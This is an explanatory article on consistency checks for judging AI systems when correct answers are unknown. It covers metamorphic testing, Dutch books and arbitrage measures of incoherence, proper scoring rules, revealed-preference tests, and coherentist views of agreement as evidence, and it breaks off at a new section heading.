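# Consistency and coherence checks for judging AI systems when the right answers are unknown

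## Testing a system's answers against each other

A consistency check tests whether a system's answers to related questions fit together in the way the correct answers must. Suppose a language model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing this year and, in a separate conversation, a 70% chance of not passing. The two chances must add up to 100%, so at least one of them is wrong, whether or not the bill passes. Researchers use these checks on AI systems when they cannot tell whether individual answers are correct.

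The usual way to evaluate a system is to mark its answers. An examiner collects questions, records the correct answer to each (the ground truth), and counts how often the system's answers match. This works only if someone knows the correct answers.

### Questions without an answer key

Examiners have fewer reliable answers to check a system against when it is better than they are, and this is already a problem in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A typical one would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest would take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Answer keys for easier exams contain errors too. Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and found 69 where all 12 models agreed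 on one answer and the key gave another. Experts could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them, according to *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The examiners thought they could answer those questions, but chess engines have far surpassed human players. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out that although anyone can see which engine won a game, no human can reliably grade an engine's evaluation of a single mid-game position.

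Software can sometimes grade answers without anyone knowing the right one beforehand, as with formal proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and asks for a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which software verifies each step. Few judgments outside mathematics and programming can be checked this way.

Distant forecasts can eventually be checked, but too late for anyone deciding whether to rely on them now. For example, the answer to "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" won't be known until 2035.

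Legal and moral questions may never be resolved. If a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the suspect would have committed a crime if released, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the refusal was fair. Philosophers even dispute whether moral dilemmas have correct answers.

### The general form of a check

Fluri and colleagues write a check as a rule about questions and their true answers. Take questions x₁, …, xₙ with true answers y₁, …, yₙ, which may be unknown. The rule is

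P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

Here P is a relation among the questions that a person can verify by reading them, and Q is the relation that the true answers must satisfy if P holds. The tester puts each question to the model separately and checks whether the model's answers satisfy Q. If P holds and the answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing any of the true answers.

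In their example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win the cup, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If the model gives 40%, then the first number is too high, the second is too low, or both, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

Most checks belong to one of three families. Checks for *logical consistency* look for answers that cannot all be true, given what the questions mean. For example, Fluri and colleagues ask how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028, 2032 and so on. The future totals are unknown, but they cannot decrease over time. These checks also apply to contested judgments. Adding a felony to a suspect's record should not turn a refusal of bail into a release, whatever the right standard for bail may be.

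*Probabilistic coherence* is the property that a set of stated probabilities fits at least one probability distribution. The chance that women will hold over half of the Senate seats in 2035 and the chance that they will hold half or fewer must sum to one. A more demanding check uses Bayes' rule:

P(A | B) · P(B) = P(B | A) · P(A)

P(A) × P(B given A) and P(B) × P(A given B) both equal the probability that A and B both happen, so a model's separate answers for these four probabilities are consistent only if the two products match.

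*Paraphrase invariance* means giving the same answer to questions that differ in wording but not in meaning. For example, a system should give the same probability for "Will the share of Cavendish bananas in global exports fall below 50% by 2035?" and "Will the Cavendish's contribution to worldwide banana exports drop under 50% before 2035?"

The families overlap. The World Cup check starts from a logical fact about tournaments and ends in an inequality between probabilities.

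Real forecasts rarely match exactly, so testers measure the size of each violation. For an event A and its negation, Fluri and colleagues calculate the gap |Pr(A) − (1 − Pr(not A))| and count anything above 0.2 as a strong violation. The two forecasts about the bill in parliament have a gap of |0.6 − 0.3| = 0.3, so they would be a strong violation. Language models' answers to the same question also vary between runs, so the researchers asked each forecasting question several times and took the median.

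The scheme assumes that a true answer exists, even if nobody knows it, and this is open to dispute for moral questions. A weaker version does not need this assumption, because even someone who denies that there are moral facts can hold that rephrasing a dilemma should not change the verdict. A violation then shows that the verdict depends on something irrelevant, which may or may not count as an error about morality.

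### Origins in software testing

Programmers faced the same problem long before language models. Many programs have no practical "test oracle", a way to tell whether a program's output is right. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running the program again on a related input and comparing the outputs.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Suppose it returns a route from x to y of length p. Checking that this is a route is easy, but in a large network it is very hard to check that no shorter one exists. The tester can instead ask for the shortest route from y to x, which must also have length p. Or the tester can pick any stop v along the route and ask for the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y, which must add up to p. A mismatch in either test reveals a bug, even if the tester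 doesn't know the true distance. These tests are valid only if the expected relation between the answers actually holds. Chen and colleagues note that the reversed test is invalid if the network has one-way links, because the shortest route back may then have a different length.

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives the modern notation for metamorphic testing as Rᵢ ⟹ Rₒ, meaning that a relation between inputs implies a relation between outputs. Fluri and colleagues use nearly identical notation and present their method as an instance of metamorphic testing. Terragni stresses that a tester can define one relation and then generate millions of test cases from it without labelling any of them. Meta, NASA and Google have all used the technique. Most of that work concerns answers that are hard to obtain, but Fluri and colleagues applied the technique to answers that humans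 cannot obtain.

### Soundness and completeness

A method of finding errors is *sound* if every violation it reports is a real error, and *complete* if it finds every error. Consistency checks are not complete, and they are sound only where P guarantees Q.

Equivalence is easy to guarantee in mathematics, where the square of x always equals the square of −x, but harder in ordinary language. The banana questions above seem equivalent, but a careful reader could take "by 2035" to include the year 2035 and "before 2035" to exclude it. Slightly different probabilities for the two questions would then be justified. Rules about the world can fail too. Fluri and colleagues also use the rule that the men's 100 metres record cannot get slower over time, but it did when athletics officials removed Ben Johnson's 1987 time for doping.

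In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier work on language tasks, automated 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. They checked more than 900 of the violations by hand and judged that only about 62% were real errors. The most common cause of a false alarm was an automatic rewording that changed the input too much or too little. One misspelling rule changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", and the test still required the same answer. In other cases the software treated two acceptable answers as a contradiction, such as "son" and "successor" for how Charles II was related to Charles I. These false alarms don't undermine the logic of the checks, but a violation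 from an automated test is only as reliable as the rewording it used. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand for this reason, and they say they may still have missed some bad ones.

Better paraphrasing cannot achieve completeness, because many false answers satisfy Q, as the true ones do. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the World Cup, Senate and banana checks, and even the Bayes' rule check, where both sides equal 0.25. A tester could expose it by asking about three outcomes that exclude each other, since its answers would sum to 150%. But a model whose probabilities came from a single coherent but badly mistaken picture of the world would pass that check and any other based on the laws of probability.

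Another limitation is that a tester can try only some of the possible questions. One counterexample proves a model inconsistent, but proving it consistent across all inputs is infeasible for most properties. In 1998, Chen and colleagues described the same asymmetry in the computer scientist Manuel Blum's "program checkers". An output that the checker rejects is definitely wrong, but one that it accepts may still be wrong.

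Cho and colleagues had answer keys for their test questions, so they could count how many errors the check missed. In about 27% of their test groups, the model's original answer was wrong but the check passed. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the check failed. The check therefore missed nearly three out of four wrong answers, although some of those answers were probably acceptable ones that the key did not list.

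Newer models show the same pattern. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and financial reports. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as by reordering the options, rewording the text or translating it. Of the wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8 on a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The checks were still informative, since the odds of an error were about eight times higher where the answers were inconsistent. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the error rate by about a third, but most of the errors would have remained among the answers kept.

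### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

For forecasts, it is easy to run together several properties that come apart.

*Accuracy* is closeness to the ground truth. For yes-or-no answers it is simply the share that are correct. For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities pᵢ and the outcomes xᵢ, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

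Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the measure in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice as large.

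*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

Both measures need outcomes, but probabilistic coherence can be checked without them, even for questions about 2035. It depends only on whether the stated probabilities are consistent with each other. The usual argument for coherence is that someone who bets according to incoherent probabilities can be offered a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

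In a hypothetical example, two forecasters each state a chance of rain and, separately, a chance of no rain every morning for ten days, and it rains on three of those days.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain | Chance of no rain | Coherent? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% every day | 10% every day | Yes | 0.57 |
| B | 95% on the wet days, 5% on the dry days | 15% on the wet days, 85% on the dry days | No | 0.01 |

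A's probabilities add up to 100% every morning, so A passes the check, but its forecasts are nearly useless. B fails every day because its probabilities add up to 110% on wet days and 90% on dry ones, yet its forecasts are more useful for deciding whether to take an umbrella. A is also badly calibrated, since it gave 90% to an event that happened three times in ten.

Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A third forecaster who said 30% for rain and 70% for no rain every morning would be coherent and perfectly calibrated over these ten days, with a Brier score of 0.21, but would never distinguish wet days from dry ones. Brier compared this strategy with ten real forecasts from a period in which it also rained three times. On his doubled scale, the actual forecaster scored 0.19, against 0.42 for repeating 30% throughout. The actual forecaster did better by giving probabilities close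 to 0 or 100% on the right days.

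## What the mathematics of betting guarantees

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two teams in a cup final a 60% chance of winning. One of them must win, so the chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. A bettor can profit from this mistake if the forecaster treats probabilities as prices. The forecaster will then buy or sell, at 60 cents each, tickets that pay $1 if a given team wins. The bettor sells the forecaster one ticket on each team, for $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor hands back $1 and keeps 20 cents, whichever team wins.

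The two sales form a Dutch book. Each is fair by the forecaster's own probabilities, because a 60% chance of a dollar is worth 60 cents, but together they guarantee the forecaster a loss. If the forecaster had given each team 40%, the bettor would have bought both tickets for 80 cents and collected a dollar.

### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a Dutch book is possible exactly when the stated probabilities contradict each other, meaning that no probability distribution fits them all. This holds for any finite list of events with known logical relations.

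No one can guarantee a profit by betting against coherent probabilities. If the probabilities all come from one distribution, every bet priced at them has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of those bets. A combination that averages zero cannot make a profit in every outcome.

A bettor can always exploit incoherent probabilities, and the reason is geometric. A forecast corresponds to a point with one coordinate for each event, so the forecast for the final is (0.6, 0.6). Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that doesn't, so the outcomes of the final are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the outcome points. Here they form the straight line between the two points, where the coordinates add up to one. There is always a flat boundary between an incoherent forecast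 and the coherent set, and the direction at right angles to that boundary determines how much the bettor should stake on each event and on which side.

Philosophers have long argued about what the theorem shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey had already mentioned in passing that incoherent people are open to such bets, and many writers have concluded that incoherence is irrational. Critics reply that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and that the same bets with the sides reversed would give that person a sure gain. These objections concern what people ought to believe and don't affect the mathematics. Tests of an AI system use the bets only to detect and measure contradictions, so nobody has to place them.

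### Measuring the contradiction

A bettor who can win 20 cents for certain can win $20 million by selling a hundred million tickets of each kind. Without a limit on stakes, the test can therefore only show whether a Dutch book exists, which is how *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, cap the total stake at one unit and ask how much profit the bettor can guarantee.

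Let p₁, …, pₙ be the stated probabilities of events E₁, …, Eₙ, and list the possible outcomes 1, …, m in enough detail to settle every event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event Eᵢ happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The arbitrage profit is

ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j. The bettor chooses stakes that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible. Finding those stakes is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly if the list of outcomes isn't too long. In the cup final, the best plan is to stake half a unit against each team, for a guaranteed profit of 0.1. This matches the 20 cents above, where the stakes totalled two dollars instead of one unit.

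The same number also measures a distance:

ℓ(p) = min over π of [ max over i of |π(Eᵢ) − pᵢ| ]

Here π is any probability distribution over the outcomes, and π(Eᵢ) is the probability it gives to event Eᵢ. The formula finds the coherent forecast closest to the stated one, measuring distance by the largest change to any single probability. For the final, the closest coherent forecast is 0.5 for each team, which changes each stated probability by 0.1.

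Andrews and Sarkar derive this equality by imagining an opponent who tries to keep the bettor's profit down. Letting the opponent choose a distribution over outcomes instead of a single outcome doesn't change the result, since an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. The minimax theorem, a classic result in game theory, then allows the opponent to move first without changing the value of the game. The bettor's best reply is to put the whole unit on the event whose stated probability differs most from its probability under the opponent's distribution, and the expected profit equals that difference. So the opponent picks the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) traces the equality to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and by De Bona and Finger in 2015.

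The distance reading gives a tester a minimum size for the error, which the betting story doesn't. The true probabilities are themselves coherent, so they can't be closer to the stated forecast than the closest coherent forecast is. At least one stated probability must therefore differ from the true one by ℓ(p) or more. If each team really has a 50% chance, both forecasts for the final are off by 0.1. If the first team's true chance is 60%, the first forecast is exactly right and the second is off by 0.2. The tester doesn't know the true chances, but whatever they are, at least one forecast is off by 0.1 or more. Someone who doubts that a single match has a "true probability" can substitute any coherent standard, such as the probabilities that an ideal forecaster would give on the same information.

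Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to forecasts of stock returns. They divided a stock's return on the next trading day into four ranges, scaled by how much the stock usually moves, and asked models in separate conversations about each range and about combinations of ranges. In one unusually incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 lower.

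To exploit this, the bettor buys a ticket that pays a third of a unit if the stock makes a small fall and another that pays the same if it makes a small rise, and sells a ticket that pays a third of a unit on the combined event. If the stock makes a small move, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one ticket and pays out the same amount on the combined event. If it makes a large move, none of the tickets pays. Either way the bettor keeps a third of the price difference, which is 0.01113. This number also measures how far the forecasts are from coherence, because raising the first two probabilities by 0.01113 and lowering the third by the same amount would make them coherent. So at least one of the three forecasts was wrong by 1.1 percentage points or more, which we can tell without knowing what the stock did.

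The linear program is also more thorough than a collection of separate checks, each of which finds only one kind of mistake, such as probabilities of an event and its negation that don't add up to one. If the arbitrage profit is zero, some probability distribution fits every answer, so no other test of the same probabilities could find a contradiction among them.

### A better score whatever happens

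Incoherent forecasts are also less accurate than they could be, which matters even when nobody is betting. Suppose a judge scores the forecasts for the final by adding up the squared errors, so that a lower score is better. The forecaster gave each team a 60% chance of winning, which scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever team wins. Forecasts of 50% for each team would have scored 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The forecaster could therefore have guaranteed a better score by changing both numbers before the match.

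Geometrically, the total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual outcome. The perpendicular from (0.6, 0.6) meets the line of coherent forecasts at (0.5, 0.5). Moving the forecast there brings it closer to both ends of the line, which are the two possible outcomes.

In general, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome, and no other forecast scores at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. De Finetti proved this for squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for every continuous *proper* scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe.

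Squared error is proper. Someone who believes that an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 for forecasting 60% and 0.2425 for forecasting 65%. Absolute error is improper, because the same person expects a penalty of 0.48 for forecasting 60% and only 0.47 for forecasting 65%. The guarantee can fail for improper rules. Under absolute error, for example, the incoherent and coherent forecasts for the final both score 1, whoever wins. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the guarantee to many proper rules that do more than add up a separate score for each event.

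The philosopher James Joyce used this kind of reasoning in 1998 to defend coherence without relying on bets. If the aim of belief is accuracy, he argued, it makes no sense to hold one set of beliefs when another is certain to be more accurate.

The improvement also has a guaranteed minimum size. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, measure incoherence as the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, using the distance that corresponds to the scoring rule. Moving to that forecast improves the score by at least that distance, whatever the outcome. For squared error, the distance is the sum of the squared changes. For the final, this is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, exactly the improvement from 0.52 to 0.50.

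The gain can also be larger than the minimum. Predd and colleagues consider forecasts of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for a second event that must happen if the first does. For example, a team that wins the World Cup must have survived the group stage. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both events.

| What happens | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.75 and 0.75 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
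| The team wins the cup | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| It survives the group stage but doesn't win | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| It goes out in the group stage | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

A guaranteed improvement is not always the best available correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes an example by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. A trick coin has a known 70% chance of landing heads, and someone assigns probabilities of 0.7 to heads and 0.6 to tails. The sensible repair is to keep the 0.7 and lower the 0.6 to 0.3. But this pair scores worse than the original if the coin lands tails, and every pair that is certain to beat the original changes the correct 0.7. Given the coin's real chances, the nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45, has a higher average penalty (0.465) than the sensible repair (0.42). The theorem is based only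 on the stated numbers and leaves out any evidence that one of them is right.

It also assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. A published warning that a bank will probably fail, for example, may cause a run on it. When changing the forecast can change the outcome, comparing forecasts outcome by outcome no longer shows which would do better.

### Small contradictions and noise

A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 50.1% to its negation is incoherent under the strict definition. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes an election model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Such a small difference is not a sensible reason to discard the model. A useful measure of incoherence has to rise gradually with the size of the contradiction, so that small differences count for little.

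Andrews and Sarkar's capped profit treats a gap of ten percentage points the same way at every level of probability. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation have an arbitrage profit of 0.05, and so do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01. The second pair seems worse because the forecast of 0.89 implies an 11% chance of the negation, which is eleven times the 1% given by the other forecast.

Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a bettor trading with an automated market maker, a program that changes its price as people trade. Under its logarithmic payment rule, a trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Because each trade moves the price, the bettor can't repeat a profitable bet forever, and the profit stays finite for probabilities between 0 and 1 without a cap on stakes.

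In the cup final, the bettor moves both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. The bettor loses log(0.6/0.5), about 0.182, on the team that wins and gains log(0.5/0.4), about 0.223, on the team that loses, for a profit of about 0.041 whoever wins. The new forecasts beat the old ones by the same amount on the logarithmic scoring rule, another proper rule, so this measure gives both the guaranteed profit and the guaranteed improvement in accuracy.

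For an event with stated probability p and a negation with stated probability q, the largest guaranteed profit is

V(p, q) = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

This gives V(0.5, 0.6) ≈ 0.01 and V(0.5, 0.51) ≈ 0.0001, so a gap ten times smaller gives a value about a hundred times smaller. V(0.89, 0.01) is about 0.057, nearly six times V(0.5, 0.6).

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, the level reached when a forecaster gives two mutually exclusive outcomes a total probability of about 110%. They chose this threshold by judgment rather than deriving it from a theorem. Measuring inconsistency as profit gives very different checks the same unit, so a tester can add the profit from a failed Bayes' rule check to the profit from a mismatch between two paraphrases. Fluri and colleagues had used a separate measure for each kind of check, which made totals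 hard to interpret.

Averaging several runs before measuring removes some of the noise. The capped profit measured on the average is never higher than the average of the capped profits from the separate runs, because contradictions in opposite directions partly cancel. Averaging does not reduce a contradiction that is the same in every run.

### Coherent and wrong

None of these results limits how bad a coherent forecaster can be. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a dogmatist who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%, and so gives probability 1 to every event that fits this prediction and 0 to every other event. These probabilities fit a distribution that puts all the probability on a single outcome, so the arbitrage profit is zero for any set of questions. In the cup final, a dogmatist who is certain that the losing team will win scores 1² + 1² = 2, the worst possible total.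 The incoherent forecaster who gave each team 60% scored 0.52.

Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster at the opposite extreme, who answers 50% to every question, also passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

The dominance theorem guarantees that an incoherent forecaster could have scored better with some coherent forecast, but not that every coherent forecaster scores better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 0.9 and its negation 0.2, while another gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The first is incoherent, with an arbitrage profit of 0.05, and the second is coherent. If the event happens, the first scores 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 and the second scores 0.95² + 0.95² = 1.805, where lower is better. The first forecaster could have done slightly better with 0.85 and 0.15, which would have scored 0.045 if the event happened and 1.445 instead of 1.45 if it didn't. In practice, coherent models do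 tend to be more accurate, as Andrews and Sarkar found, and as Paleka and colleagues also found.

The lower bound on error has the same limitation. An arbitrage profit of 0.1 proves that some forecast is off by at least 0.1, but a profit of zero puts no upper limit on the error.

### Dependence on the questions

The arbitrage profit depends on which events the tester asks about. A tester who asks only about the first team in the final gets 60% and finds nothing wrong. The forecasts for a small fall and a small rise in the stock price are compatible on their own, and the contradiction appears only with the third question. Adding questions to a set while keeping the existing answers can raise the measured profit but never lower it. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable, and a low score may only mean that the questions were barely related.

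A thorough search for contradictions between pairs of answers can still miss contradictions among three or more. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen, a forecaster who always answers 50% passes every check on any two of them, because two mutually exclusive events can each have a 50% chance. The three answers together are inconsistent, and the arbitrage profit on them is one sixth.

Checking everything at once soon becomes impractical because the linear program needs a list of the possible outcomes, and for unrelated yes-or-no events the list doubles with each new event. Twenty events have about a million combined outcomes, and fifty have about a quadrillion. Shortcuts exist for some sets of questions, but as Dragonevskiy notes, the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Limiting each check to a few events keeps the work manageable but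 misses contradictions that involve more of them.

The tester must also know how the events are related. Under the laws of probability, a mathematical truth has probability 1 and a mathematical falsehood has probability 0, so a model that gives 50% to an open conjecture is strictly speaking incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses similar cases as a difficulty for the view that rational people are always coherent, since 50% may be a reasonable answer given the evidence. A bettor could exploit this incoherence only by knowing whether the conjecture is true, and consistency checks are meant to work without that knowledge.

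A model can have a good statistical reason to answer different wordings of one question differently. Dragonevskiy imagines a model trained on the work of two writers with recognisably different styles, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. If style identifies the writer 70% of the time, a model that has learned this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other. A bettor can sell a bet on the claim at 0.7, buy the same bet at 0.3 and keep the difference of 0.4, whether or not the claim is true. Both probabilities are correct for the training text, where style is evidence of who is writing. But a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim, so at least one of the answers is wrong as a forecast. Training on more text of the same kind would not remove the problem.

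For this reason it matters whose beliefs the answers are supposed to express. A language model can play many roles, and answers given in two different roles may reasonably disagree. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for coherence only within that role. Andrews and Sarkar add that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not reflect anything that should be called belief.

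### From forecasts to choices

De Finetti's result is what economists call a representation theorem. It states that behaviour obeys certain rules if and only if some underlying object, here a probability distribution, can explain it. Andrews proposes in *Revealed Rationality* using other theorems of this type to test AI systems' choices as well as their predictions.

A theorem published by the economist Sydney Afriat in 1967 concerns spending. Suppose a user gives a shopping assistant $10 for apples and bread. When apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, the assistant buys two apples and four loaves. When apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time it spends the full $10, though the other basket would have cost $8. The first purchase implies that it prefers the basket with more bread, and the second implies the reverse. No stable preference can explain both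 purchases, as long as more food is better than less.

By Afriat's theorem, a utility function can explain a buyer's choices over any finite number of purchases if and only if those choices obey the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. A utility function scores baskets of goods consistently, and it explains the choices if the buyer always picked the highest-scoring basket they could afford. Choosing basket x when basket y was affordable reveals a preference for x over y, and such preferences can form chains. The axiom requires that if a chain leads from x to y, x must have cost at least as much as y when the buyer chose y.

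This test also has a graded version. The tester shrinks the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradictions disappear, and the buyer's score is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which this happens. A consistent buyer scores 1. The shopping assistant scores 0.8, because the rejected basket cost 80% of the budget each time. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong in which GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, averaged more than 0.997 and did better than human subjects. The tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, and Andrews suggests that richer tasks could be more demanding.

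A system might also have coherent probabilities and stable preferences but fail to combine them, for example by calling a crash unlikely while investing as if it were certain. A 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito covers this case. The system divides money among investments that pay out in different circumstances, and the theorem gives the exact conditions under which one set of probabilities and one utility function explain all its choices, assuming it dislikes risk or is neutral about it. This standard is stricter, and Andrews notes that some departures from it may be desirable. A cautious system might reasonably prefer a known risk to an unknown one, which would violate the theorem's conditions.

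Andrews proposes these measures both for evaluation and as penalties during training, but warns that they can't replace other ways of judging a system. The theorems guarantee that some probabilities and some utility function explain the behaviour, but he notes that "both could be terrible". An investment system that is almost sure of a crash for no good reason can still invest in perfect agreement with that belief. A shopping assistant that always puts cigarettes before food can pass Afriat's test with a score of 1.

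## When agreement among answers is evidence of truth

Agreement among answers is often good evidence that they are true, although a model can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. If three strangers separately report a fire at the same address, there is very probably a fire. Philosophers have long argued about when agreement makes beliefs likely to be true.

Philosophers usually use "coherence" to mean that beliefs support each other, as well as being free of contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun that the robber used, and he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. None of these follows from the other two, but each is more likely if the others are true. The philosopher C. I. Lewis defined coherence this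 way in 1946. A model's answers about banana exports and the US Senate could pass every consistency check without supporting each other.

### Coherentism and its critics

People usually justify a belief by citing other beliefs, which need reasons of their own, and so on without end. In 1985 Laurence BonJour proposed that a whole system of beliefs is justified if it is coherent enough, and that a single belief is justified by its place in such a system. This view is called coherentism.

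Critics object that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it is unclear why it should be evidence about the world outside them. Any coherent system has equally coherent alternatives that are incompatible with it. For example, a dogmatist who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% is as coherent as one who is certain that every stock will halve. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, adds that a well-written novel may be more coherent than reality.

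Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that come fairly directly from experience, such as what someone seems to see or remember. These beliefs resemble reports from witnesses, and much of the later debate is about when agreement between witnesses is good evidence.

### Two witnesses

Lewis imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence by itself. But a witness could tell a huge number of false stories, so two witnesses would rarely tell the same one by chance. When the witnesses agree, the most likely explanation is that their story is true.

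Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two independent reports that A is true. Then

P(A | E₁, E₂) / P(¬A | E₁, E₂) = [P(A) / P(¬A)] × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | ¬A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | ¬A)]

The left side is the odds on A after both reports. It equals the odds beforehand multiplied by a factor for each witness. Each factor is how many times more likely that witness is to assert A if A is true than if A is false.

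Suppose a claim A has a prior probability of 0.1, so the odds are 1 to 9, and each witness is four times as likely to assert A if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. A second, independent report raises them to 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64.

If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, the second report would be the same whether or not A is true. Its factor is 1, so the probability stays at 0.31. Lewis made the same point about witnesses who had "fudged their stories into agreement". If the second witness copies only some of the time, the second report is weaker evidence but still worth something. Suppose each witness alone would assert A 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false, but half the time the second witness copies the first.

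| The witnesses | Probability of A after both reports |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64 |
| The second copies the first half the time | 0.40 |
| The second always copies the first | 0.31 |
| Independent, but neither has any credibility | 0.10 |

Independent reports can still be statistically related. Two good witnesses often agree because they saw the same event. As Olsson explains, two reports of a claim are independent in the relevant sense if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one witness asserted it doesn't change how likely the other is to assert it.

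The last row of the table settles a dispute between Lewis and BonJour in Lewis's favor. Lewis thought that agreement can add credibility only to reports that each have some of their own, while BonJour replied that independence was enough. A witness without credibility is equally likely to assert A whether A is true or false, so the factor is 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 any number of times leaves them unchanged. Olsson proved that agreement also adds nothing when two such witnesses report different claims that support each other.

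Michael Huemer, who had given an early version of the proof, later pointed out a way around it. Suppose each of two witnesses says "guilty" half the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. The witnesses always give the same answer if the suspect is guilty, and answer independently if not. Neither report is evidence alone, but both witnesses say "guilty" half the time if the suspect is guilty and only a quarter of the time otherwise. Their agreement therefore doubles the odds of guilt, which raises a probability of 0.1 to about 0.18. In his review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, Huemer (2006) concedes that assuming this pattern is no easier to justify than assuming independence and credibility.

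### More coherent, less probable

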